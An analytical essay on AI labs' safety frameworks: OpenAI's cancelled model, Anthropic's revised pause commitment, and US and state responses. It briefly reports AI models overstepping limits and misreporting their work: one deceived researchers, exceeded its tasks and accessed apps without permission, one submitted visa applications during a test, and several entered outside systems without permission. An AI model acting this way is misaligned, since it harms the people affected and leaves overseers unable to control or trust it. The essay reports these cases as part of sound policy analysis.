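At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

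OpenAI confirmed the cancellation in a statement to CTV News, so the case doesn't depend on anonymous sources. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. The company also said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests.

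The statement is milder than the headlines and doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, though the framework could be connected. It requires OpenAI to show that a model as capable as Astra won't cause severe harm if it is misaligned, and one suggested argument is that the model reliably follows instructions. A model that oversteps its authority would weaken that argument. But OpenAI gave no such reason, and the failings Jain described would make the model a worse product anyway, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work.

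OpenAI also hasn't published the standard that the model missed, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is or whether the next model meets it. xAI released a model that exceeded its published numerical limit, while OpenAI cancelled one for missing this unpublished standard. Someone predicting the two decisions from the companies' published rules would probably have got both wrong.

Cancelling a nearly finished model is still costly, and it is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI's other releases reduced that cost, however. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it told CTV News that others meeting its safety standard would follow soon.

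## Anthropic's pause commitment: what outsiders relied on and what changed

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to stop training or releasing more capable models if the company couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The promise had never triggered a pause when Anthropic dropped it. In the argument that followed, employees and critics wrote down what they had understood the promise to mean, so this is an unusually well-documented case of people believing a safety framework.

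### The promise and its exceptions

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). "Scaling" means training larger and more capable models. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy had a narrow exception that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

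In October 2024 Anthropic made this exception much broader. Under the later wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The first sentence of the policy still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the exception was in footnote 17.

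Version 2.2 also allowed several steps short of a pause. If a model needed Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and the company couldn't provide them at once, it would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the problem was the risk of theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

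Anthropic had written very little about the next level, ASL-4, except that security at that level should prevent theft by governments. Outsiders therefore knew that Anthropic was supposed to stop if it fell short of ASL-4, but not what else ASL-4 would require.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company argues that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore moved its strictest safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it promised to promote but did not commit to following alone.

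Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons.

| Version | When Anthropic would have to hold back | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | In an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
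| 3.0, February 2026 | It had a clear lead and couldn't show that the risk was contained, or all its close rivals could show this and its own protection was weaker | In other cases, if it judged that the benefits justified the risk |

Under version 2.2, the promise to pause held unless Anthropic had reason to think a rival was reckless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that everyone who is close is careful. The company concedes that it will often lack this information. It can now go ahead when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas version 2.2 required it to hold back. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. This is true when its lead is small or doubtful, but the policy still requires a delay when its lead is clear.

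Anthropic replaced the promise with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on. The goals include keeping records of all its critical development work and building an internal testing team that finds more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". By April it had reported meeting two of them, but one only required it to launch some ambitious security projects and the other to write an internal report.

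Version 3.0 required outside review of the Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. It also dropped cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed as a capability under investigation. Less than six months later, OpenAI was holding back Astra because of its cyber capabilities.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), issued in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Previously, the company only had to consult the trust about reviewers, so the change made outside review more independent. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

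Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) changed who inside the company sees the complete Risk Reports. In Version 3.0, Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, reasoning that employees could object if the public version left out too much. Now at least 200 employees receive the complete text, and the rest receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic also agreed to disclose where it had redacted the public version.

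The July revision also made the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet. Under version 3.1, AI progress had to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Version 3.4 also requires it to be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady or slowing trend wouldn't qualify even if AI was doing much of the work. This argument is technically reasonable, but METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the middle of that month. If a company can redefine a threshold as it gets close to meeting it, outsiders have to check each new definition as well as the test results.

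### What Anthropic's staff told people

The best evidence of what outsiders were told is a written exchange in which a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's sentence about pausing, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Mowshowitz interprets this reply as an attack on anyone who doubted that the promise was firm.

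After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the limits were, not that Anthropic would never change them. His colleague Drake Thomas agreed that critics had taken the exchange out of context. The wording fits this defence, because the critic had asked what the conditions were. But someone who read that Anthropic "commits to pausing" under very clear conditions would reasonably have expected it to pause if those conditions arose.

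Other evidence comes from two critics' memories. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some said Anthropic was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. Ruben Bloom remembers hearing in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the abilities of the most advanced models, and later that the scaling policy was the reason to worry less. Neither man names the employees, and both were already unhappy with Anthropic when they gave these accounts.

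Thomas supports the general picture, however, and he had little to gain by doing so. He wrote that the text of the first version, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also holds Anthropic responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. These admissions from two employees leave little doubt that Anthropic encouraged people to believe in a firmer promise than the policy contained.

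Much of the encouragement came from conversations rather than from the document. Anyone who read footnote 17 in 2025 knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival did, but someone who had only heard from an employee that the company had bound itself to its commitments would not have known this. A published policy can therefore reassure people who never read it, if staff describe it as firmer than it is.

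### Whether anyone checked less

Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. He thinks many people who feared AI had treated the policy as a compromise in which Anthropic could keep building more powerful models because it would stop when they became too dangerous to handle. If so, some of them would have opposed the company without the promise. Habryka similarly thinks the promise helped employees get critics "off their back".

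Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, wrote that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. He thought it plausible, but couldn't confirm, that the commitments had also helped attract investors.

Thomas accepted part of this. He expected that staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics, and said it had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the talk of not pushing forward the most advanced models. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the policy was meant to make binding rules more likely by showing that companies could follow them. He declined to comment on fundraising.

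None of this shows that any particular person scrutinized Anthropic less because of the promise. Habryka heard many of the assurances while he was questioning staff about another promise he suspected the company of breaking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, says he never believed in the policy. The researchers from MIRI were watching closely enough in 2025 to notice that Anthropic had deleted its promise to plan its finances for a pause.

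The people who write about Anthropic's pause commitment are also the least likely to have relaxed because of it. Someone who read about the policy, felt reassured and turned to another problem would have left no record. Better evidence would be a dated message showing that a campaigner or an official dropped a plan because Anthropic had promised to pause. Recruitment is also hard to interpret, because a worried researcher who joined Anthropic was no longer an outside critic but may have improved the company's own testing.

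The case therefore gives strong evidence that people believed the promise, some evidence that it affected their choices, and no direct evidence that outsiders became less vigilant.

### The safeguards the policy produced

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks the old policy achieved a good deal, and his main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help. He says Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons than it would have without a policy of this kind.

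Anthropic built programs called classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky says researchers gave them priority largely because the policy required strong protection. Deploying them took co-operation across the company. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply inside the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had triggered them, and someone had to decide which customers to exempt. Firms that resold access to the models had to use the same protection. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to co-operate.

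This is among the best evidence that a published framework can improve a company's conduct. It comes from an employee, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. But Karnofsky's account is detailed, and it is more credible because he says he is unsure whether this protection was worth all the effort. The policy also led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, to make models harder to steal, but he worries that this drew attention away from ordinary security work.

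Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mainly through embarrassment, not the threat of a pause. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. Since then, when colleagues have proposed weakening a safeguard, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. If he is right, Anthropic could give up the promise to pause and keep much of the benefit. But a company has little reason to fear embarrassment unless outsiders read its reports and complain.

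### How a threatened pause can distort a risk assessment

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the ASL-4 security requirements by then without pausing, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, RAND's highest security standard, was "currently not possible". Citing SL5 somewhat overstates the difficulty, because GovAI equates the ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower.

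Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have stopped the company's main business. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

The pressure matters because the tests leave much room for judgement. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model in such doubt as if it had crossed the threshold. It did this in May 2025, when it could put the required safeguards in place.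 With ASL-4, the same rule would have required it to stop work because of doubt alone.

The made-up example below shows the effect on readers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. In the first column, the company has little to lose by admitting that the model has crossed it. In the second, the company must pause if it admits this, so it decides more of the doubtful cases in its own favour.

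| | Little to lose | Admission means a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "not crossed" when the model has not crossed | 90% | 98% |
| Reports "not crossed" when the model has crossed | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the model has crossed, after a report of "not crossed" | 9% | 21% |
| Chance that the model has crossed, after a report of "crossed" | 77% | 90% |

A reader who didn't know about the pressure would think the danger was 9% when it was really 21%. The strict promise would have misled this reader in two ways, by making the company seem trustworthy and by making its reports less reliable. But an admission is more convincing when the company loses something by making it.

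Of 100 such models, 30 have crossed the threshold. Under the strict promise, the company admits this for 12 models and pauses, but goes ahead with the other 18 without warning. Under the looser policy, it admits this for 24 models but may release them anyway, and goes ahead with the other six without warning. The looser policy is safer only if somebody acts on enough of the extra warnings.

Some evidence suggests the pressure was as Karnofsky describes. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the promise, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating junior researchers' work. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Pressure could change the result in a case this uncertain. But crossing that threshold would mainly have required a written argument that the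 risks were under control, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Anthropic's admission to investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI progress is more telling. Under version 2.2, reaching a similar threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic made the admission when meeting the threshold no longer triggered that requirement, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. The risk of being sued for misleading investors could also explain the admission. The previous day's system card was more reassuring, so dropping the promise evidently didn't make Anthropic equally frank in all its documents.

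### The case for and against the revision

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 on GovAI's blog, disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They were writing for themselves, not for GovAI.

Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. They didn't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that concluded the danger was too high but justified a release anyway. They added that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They worried less about losing that warning than some critics did, because they had never thought a pause likely.

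They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. By June, four companies had retreated from pause commitments, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that the others were following Anthropic.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if, as it argued, only collective action can solve the problem.

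To make the case for the revision, they compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to admit in advance that it wouldn't pause alone. They also welcomed Risk Reports that covered models used only inside the company, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

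The comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. But if there was even a one-in-ten chance that it would, the promise had some value, and a competitor or regulator couldn't be sure it was empty. Williams and Freund concluded that the revision's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and what other companies did next. Anthropic has made some progress in carrying it out. METR reviewed the August Risk Report three months before Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold at which such reviews can become compulsory.

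### Whether the admission made outsiders more watchful

Karnofsky considered two conclusions regulators might draw from the change. One was that companies' ideas about safety were empty talk, since the companies didn't plan to follow them, and so weren't worth turning into law. The other was that even Anthropic couldn't keep the risk low without regulation, and that existing transparency rules weren't enough. He thought the facts behind both conclusions were mostly true, and that Anthropic shouldn't accept the drawbacks of the old policy just to keep regulators from learning them.

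This is a good argument against leaving a false impression in place, but it doesn't show what regulators will conclude. An admission restores vigilance only if people respond by checking more or demanding rules, and they may instead expect less. Mowshowitz reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. But one reader who commented on his essay had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value, and another concluded that AI needed legal regulation. Two blog comments are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but they show that disappointment can make people more suspicious.

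Outsiders examined the new text closely enough to find two unclear passages, which Anthropic rewrote within six weeks. One concerned the threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which could be read as doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is a much lower bar, so the correction made it clearer what outsiders should check.

Thomas wanted critics to complain about vague goals in the Roadmap and look for faults in the methods of the Risk Reports, but he expected most of them to argue about the broken promise instead. Much of the attention did go to the promise, and Mowshowitz thought it belonged there, because a policy is harder to criticise productively when its statements aren't commitments. Habryka said he could no longer accuse anyone at Anthropic of breaking a commitment, because the company had explained at length that it wasn't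 making one. An outsider who finds that Anthropic has missed a goal now has a weaker complaint, even if the Risk Reports make the failure easier to find.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried about losing the fixed point at which a dangerous ability would stop development. Without that point, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In the numerical example, the looser policy produced twice as many warnings, but each was less dramatic than a pause. People may get used to reading that the risk has gone up a little and that the company is going ahead.

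How people treat an admission also affects what other companies will admit. The reader who had stopped trusting Anthropic was distressed that people were attacking it more fiercely than they attacked OpenAI, which this reader thought had never taken safety as seriously. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but insisted that it should still be penalized, since promises would otherwise be worthless. But if companies are penalized more for admitting a limit than for hiding it, they will learn to leave unrealistic promises in their policies.

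In April Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. This pause is narrower than the one in the 2023 policy, which also covered training, and by early December it was too recent to meet Mowshowitz's test. But a company can evidently pause without a promise to do so, and outsiders who expected nothing from Anthropic after February had lowered their expectations too far.

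## How governments have responded to AI companies' published policies

Within weeks of Anthropic publishing its first safety framework in September 2023, people who worked on AI safety disagreed about whether governments would mistake such documents for adequate protection or turn them into law. Governments have since passed laws, restricted models and signed agreements with AI companies, so these predictions can now be compared with what governments did.

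### The dispute of 2023

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards for international bodies, argued that the policies would mislead policymakers. In industries such as nuclear power, companies estimate how likely an accident is and compare that with a risk level chosen beforehand. Anthropic's policy had no such numbers. It called some dangers unlikely, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos expected officials to struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one, and to choose the weak one because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. He also doubted that companies that started with modest standards would raise them later unless governments intervened.

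Campos wanted companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and put a disclaimer at the top. In it, each company would admit that it was making its commitments alone and in the middle of a race, that it couldn't show they were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments shouldn't adopt them as public policy. The company would also point readers to the regulations it thought would be enough.

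Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of such policies, thought that even Anthropic's early version reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. He also expected the policies to help regulation by informing officials about existing practice and giving critics something specific to attack. He would have had serious reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder, though he admitted he was no expert on policy. He shared some of Campos's unease about the name, since the word "responsible" might give people a false sense of security.

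Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, described how voluntary rules could become binding. Once most companies had committed to a standard and a few were moving ahead without one, he said, governments would have an obvious reason to make the standard mandatory. He wasn't worried that a weak first law would block a better one, because he expected AI's growing economic importance to keep giving legislators new chances to act.

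Karnofsky had spent months helping to get the policies adopted. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. But he was uncomfortable opposing an improvement just because people might mistake it for a full solution. One reader replied that a policy isn't an improvement if people do make that mistake.

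### What the companies did next

Campos's prediction about the companies has proved fairly accurate. He had warned about exceptions that let a company continue if it thinks a less careful rival is the greater danger, and he was glad that Anthropic had only a weak one. A year later Anthropic widened its exception, and in 2025 OpenAI reserved a similar right. By June 2026 four companies had weakened or dropped pause commitments.

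Companies have also published fuller frameworks since 2023, and Anthropic has added Risk Reports, so Campos was too pessimistic if he expected no progress. He asked for evidence of rising standards over five years, and only three have passed. But the promises that would have burdened the companies most have generally become weaker.

Anthropic kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", but in version 3.0 it came close to one of Campos's proposals by separating what it would do alone from the stricter measures it recommended for the whole industry. The versions officials read between 2023 and 2026 didn't include that distinction.

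Some evidence also supports Christiano's prediction about urgency. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with much better protection against jailbreaks, and OpenAI's framework required part of the slowdown in the company's work on Astra.

### What the new laws require

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. Model Republic explains that all three build on the companies' own frameworks. The table gives the main terms of the two laws and the Code.

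| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Large developers of the most advanced models | Large developers of the most advanced models | Companies that sign |
| Duty concerning frameworks | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Duty to report serious incidents | To the state | To the state | To the AI Office |
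| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. But a Midas Project article in Model Republic finds three gaps in this approach. The laws set few minimum standards for a framework's contents, don't provide for independent checks on whether a company followed it, and don't stop a company from weakening it. A company therefore still chooses most of its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and judges whether it has met them.

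California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Model Republic put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, which is more than $1 million every half hour. If adding a missing safeguard delayed a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 1%, the delay would cost about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine. The European maximum for the same company would be about $600 million. A public finding that a company had broken the law could hurt it more than California's fine, especially if it was about to sell shares.

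### A legal minimum or a copy of existing practice

On a favourable reading, the companies' policies gave legislators a minimum standard that they could make compulsory. A company covered by California's SB 53 can no longer abandon its framework, and it can be fined for ignoring what it wrote. Outsiders have already used the law. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards, it could allege a violation of state law as well as a broken promise. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack also cite the law.

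On a less favourable reading, the policies led legislators to settle for requiring what companies were already doing. The best-known American developers already had frameworks, so the duty to publish one changed little for them. The duties to follow the framework and report incidents were new, but legislators went no further than the companies had on the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

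Choosing between these readings requires knowing what legislators would have passed without the frameworks. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests that the realistic alternative to a modest law was no law. Model Republic also argues that passing any law meant working with the industry's approach. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks by the time of the veto, so SB 1047's failure can't show how a stricter bill would have fared without those frameworks.

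Some people still think a light law was the right choice. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose view Model Republic describes, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Model Republic accepts this but objects to letting the regulated companies write the standards instead. It points to financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would choose the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

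Both sides of the 2023 dispute can cite SB 53 as evidence for their predictions. Hubinger expected governments to build on the companies' policies, and Campos expected them to adopt a version that was too weak. Hubinger also predicted that the first laws would make stricter ones easier to pass, which is a better test of the two views.

Hubinger was right that events would keep giving legislators chances to act, but Congress has not yet taken them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would create federal rules but temporarily override some state ones. Members of Congress have also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an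 impasse.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic supported SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was stronger than any other company's framework. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, rather than using its scaling policy. Model Republic reports that the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which isn't legally binding.

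This counts against both readings. The law required less of Anthropic than the company had already promised, so even calling the law "a copy of existing practice" is too generous. Model Republic concludes that Anthropic treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments.

A more sympathetic explanation is that having a separate legal document might let Anthropic keep its voluntary scaling policy ambitious. Anthropic often revises that policy and uses it to try out untested rules. A company that could be fined for every mistake in such a policy would have good reason to promise less.

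Anthropic made its voluntary policy less ambitious by dropping its pause commitment about two months after SB 53 took effect. The law probably didn't cause the change, since Karnofsky's reasons for it concerned competitors and the difficulty of the safeguards. Making the scaling policy legally binding wouldn't have prevented the change, because SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks. But until Anthropic revised the policy, the state could have fined the company for breaking the old commitment.

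OpenAI's legal position may have changed in a similar way. It published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, three months after the Midas Project's complaint about the Preparedness Framework. The timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting to keep its detailed promises away from the courts, but European requirements gave it another reason to write the document.

Because Anthropic has two safety frameworks, people are more likely to feel reassured when they shouldn't. Someone who hears that the law requires Anthropic to follow its safety framework will probably think of the better-known one. A legislator who makes this mistake would believe that the state can enforce promises that Anthropic is free to break.

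### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the federal executive order of 2 June to that announcement. In this case, a company's disclosure made officials more watchful.

Officials disagreed about how strict the executive order should be. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

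Trump's executive order calls for a voluntary process in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to design the process, and also had to create a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it would cover. The order begins by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), and it rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without Congress or some existing legal authority.

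Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The measure cut off public access to both models, although the Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

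The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the nominally voluntary system licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument.

The US government had finished its rules for reviewing AI models by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish them. Although the government was watching AI companies more closely, the public couldn't tell what a model had to do to pass or judge how good the oversight was.

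### The accord and the instruction to report incidents

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company should have:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
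- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord was not legally binding, though it left open the possibility that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

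Two weeks later the administration demanded more of AI companies. One of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test, which prompted the first action of the government's new AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour. Its leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They also planned a reporting system and commissioned a study of AI's risks, but didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

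On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. The six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. (SpaceX appears on this list in place of xAI.)

### Displacement or intervention

The federal actions of 2026 give mixed evidence of regulatory displacement.

| Action in 2026 | Could companies refuse? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
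| June order on early access | Yes, on paper | Little, because the administration already opposed regulation |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | No | Intervention despite a published policy |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes, but at some risk | Intervention despite a published policy |
| September accord | Yes | Possible displacement |
| October instruction to report incidents | Unclear | Intervention after an incident |
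| December dates for auditors | Yes | Possible displacement |

The export controls are the clearest evidence against the idea that a good policy makes officials less vigilant. Anthropic scored highest in both Stelling and colleagues' study and the *AI Safety Index*, but the government still restricted its models. Under the 33/50 programme, inspectors scrutinised companies less if they joined. The accord does not similarly favour companies with better policies, since its terms are the same for Anthropic, which got a C+ in the index, and xAI, which got an F.

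The accord is the best candidate for a case in which companies' own policies displaced outside oversight across the whole industry. President Trump, while opposing legislation, praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen and said that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Nearly all the best-known American developers had signed, and in the packaging experiments, support for regulation fell most when all companies took part. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety frameworks, were not among the six signatories.

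But self-regulation displaces government action only if officials would otherwise have done more. In 1995, the German government held back a particular tax and ordinance in return for a promise from industry. No comparable bargain is known in Washington, where Trump had opposed AI legislation well before the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reasons unrelated to self-regulation, saying that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

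### What else could explain these decisions

California, New York and the European Union adopted binding rules, while the US federal government mostly avoided them. Officials in all four governments could read the same company policies, so the policies alone can't explain the federal government's choice. The policies may still have influenced the binding rules, since all three sets of rules made a company's own framework central.

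The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of published policies. A lobbyist who wants to stop a bill can cite a company's framework as proof that the bill is unnecessary. A company can also lobby for a law that suits it, as Anthropic may have done with SB 53. Sacks's reported intervention in May shows how much influence one adviser might have, but nothing suggests that he relied on the companies' policies.

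The export controls are the strongest evidence of government vigilance, but the government's dispute with Anthropic makes them harder to interpret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously frightened by Fable. The two sides had been fighting for months because Anthropic wanted limits on military use of its models. If the controls were a punishment, they are weak evidence of how officials respond to safety policies. However, the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate.

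The restriction on GPT-5.6 is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its co-operation may have resulted from the same dispute. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules. Under such a system, companies can't easily use safety work to earn lighter treatment, because they don't know what officials are looking for.

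Security incidents probably had more influence than any framework. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The signatories promised to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which closely matches those incidents. The incidents would have made officials more watchful whether or not the companies had published policies.

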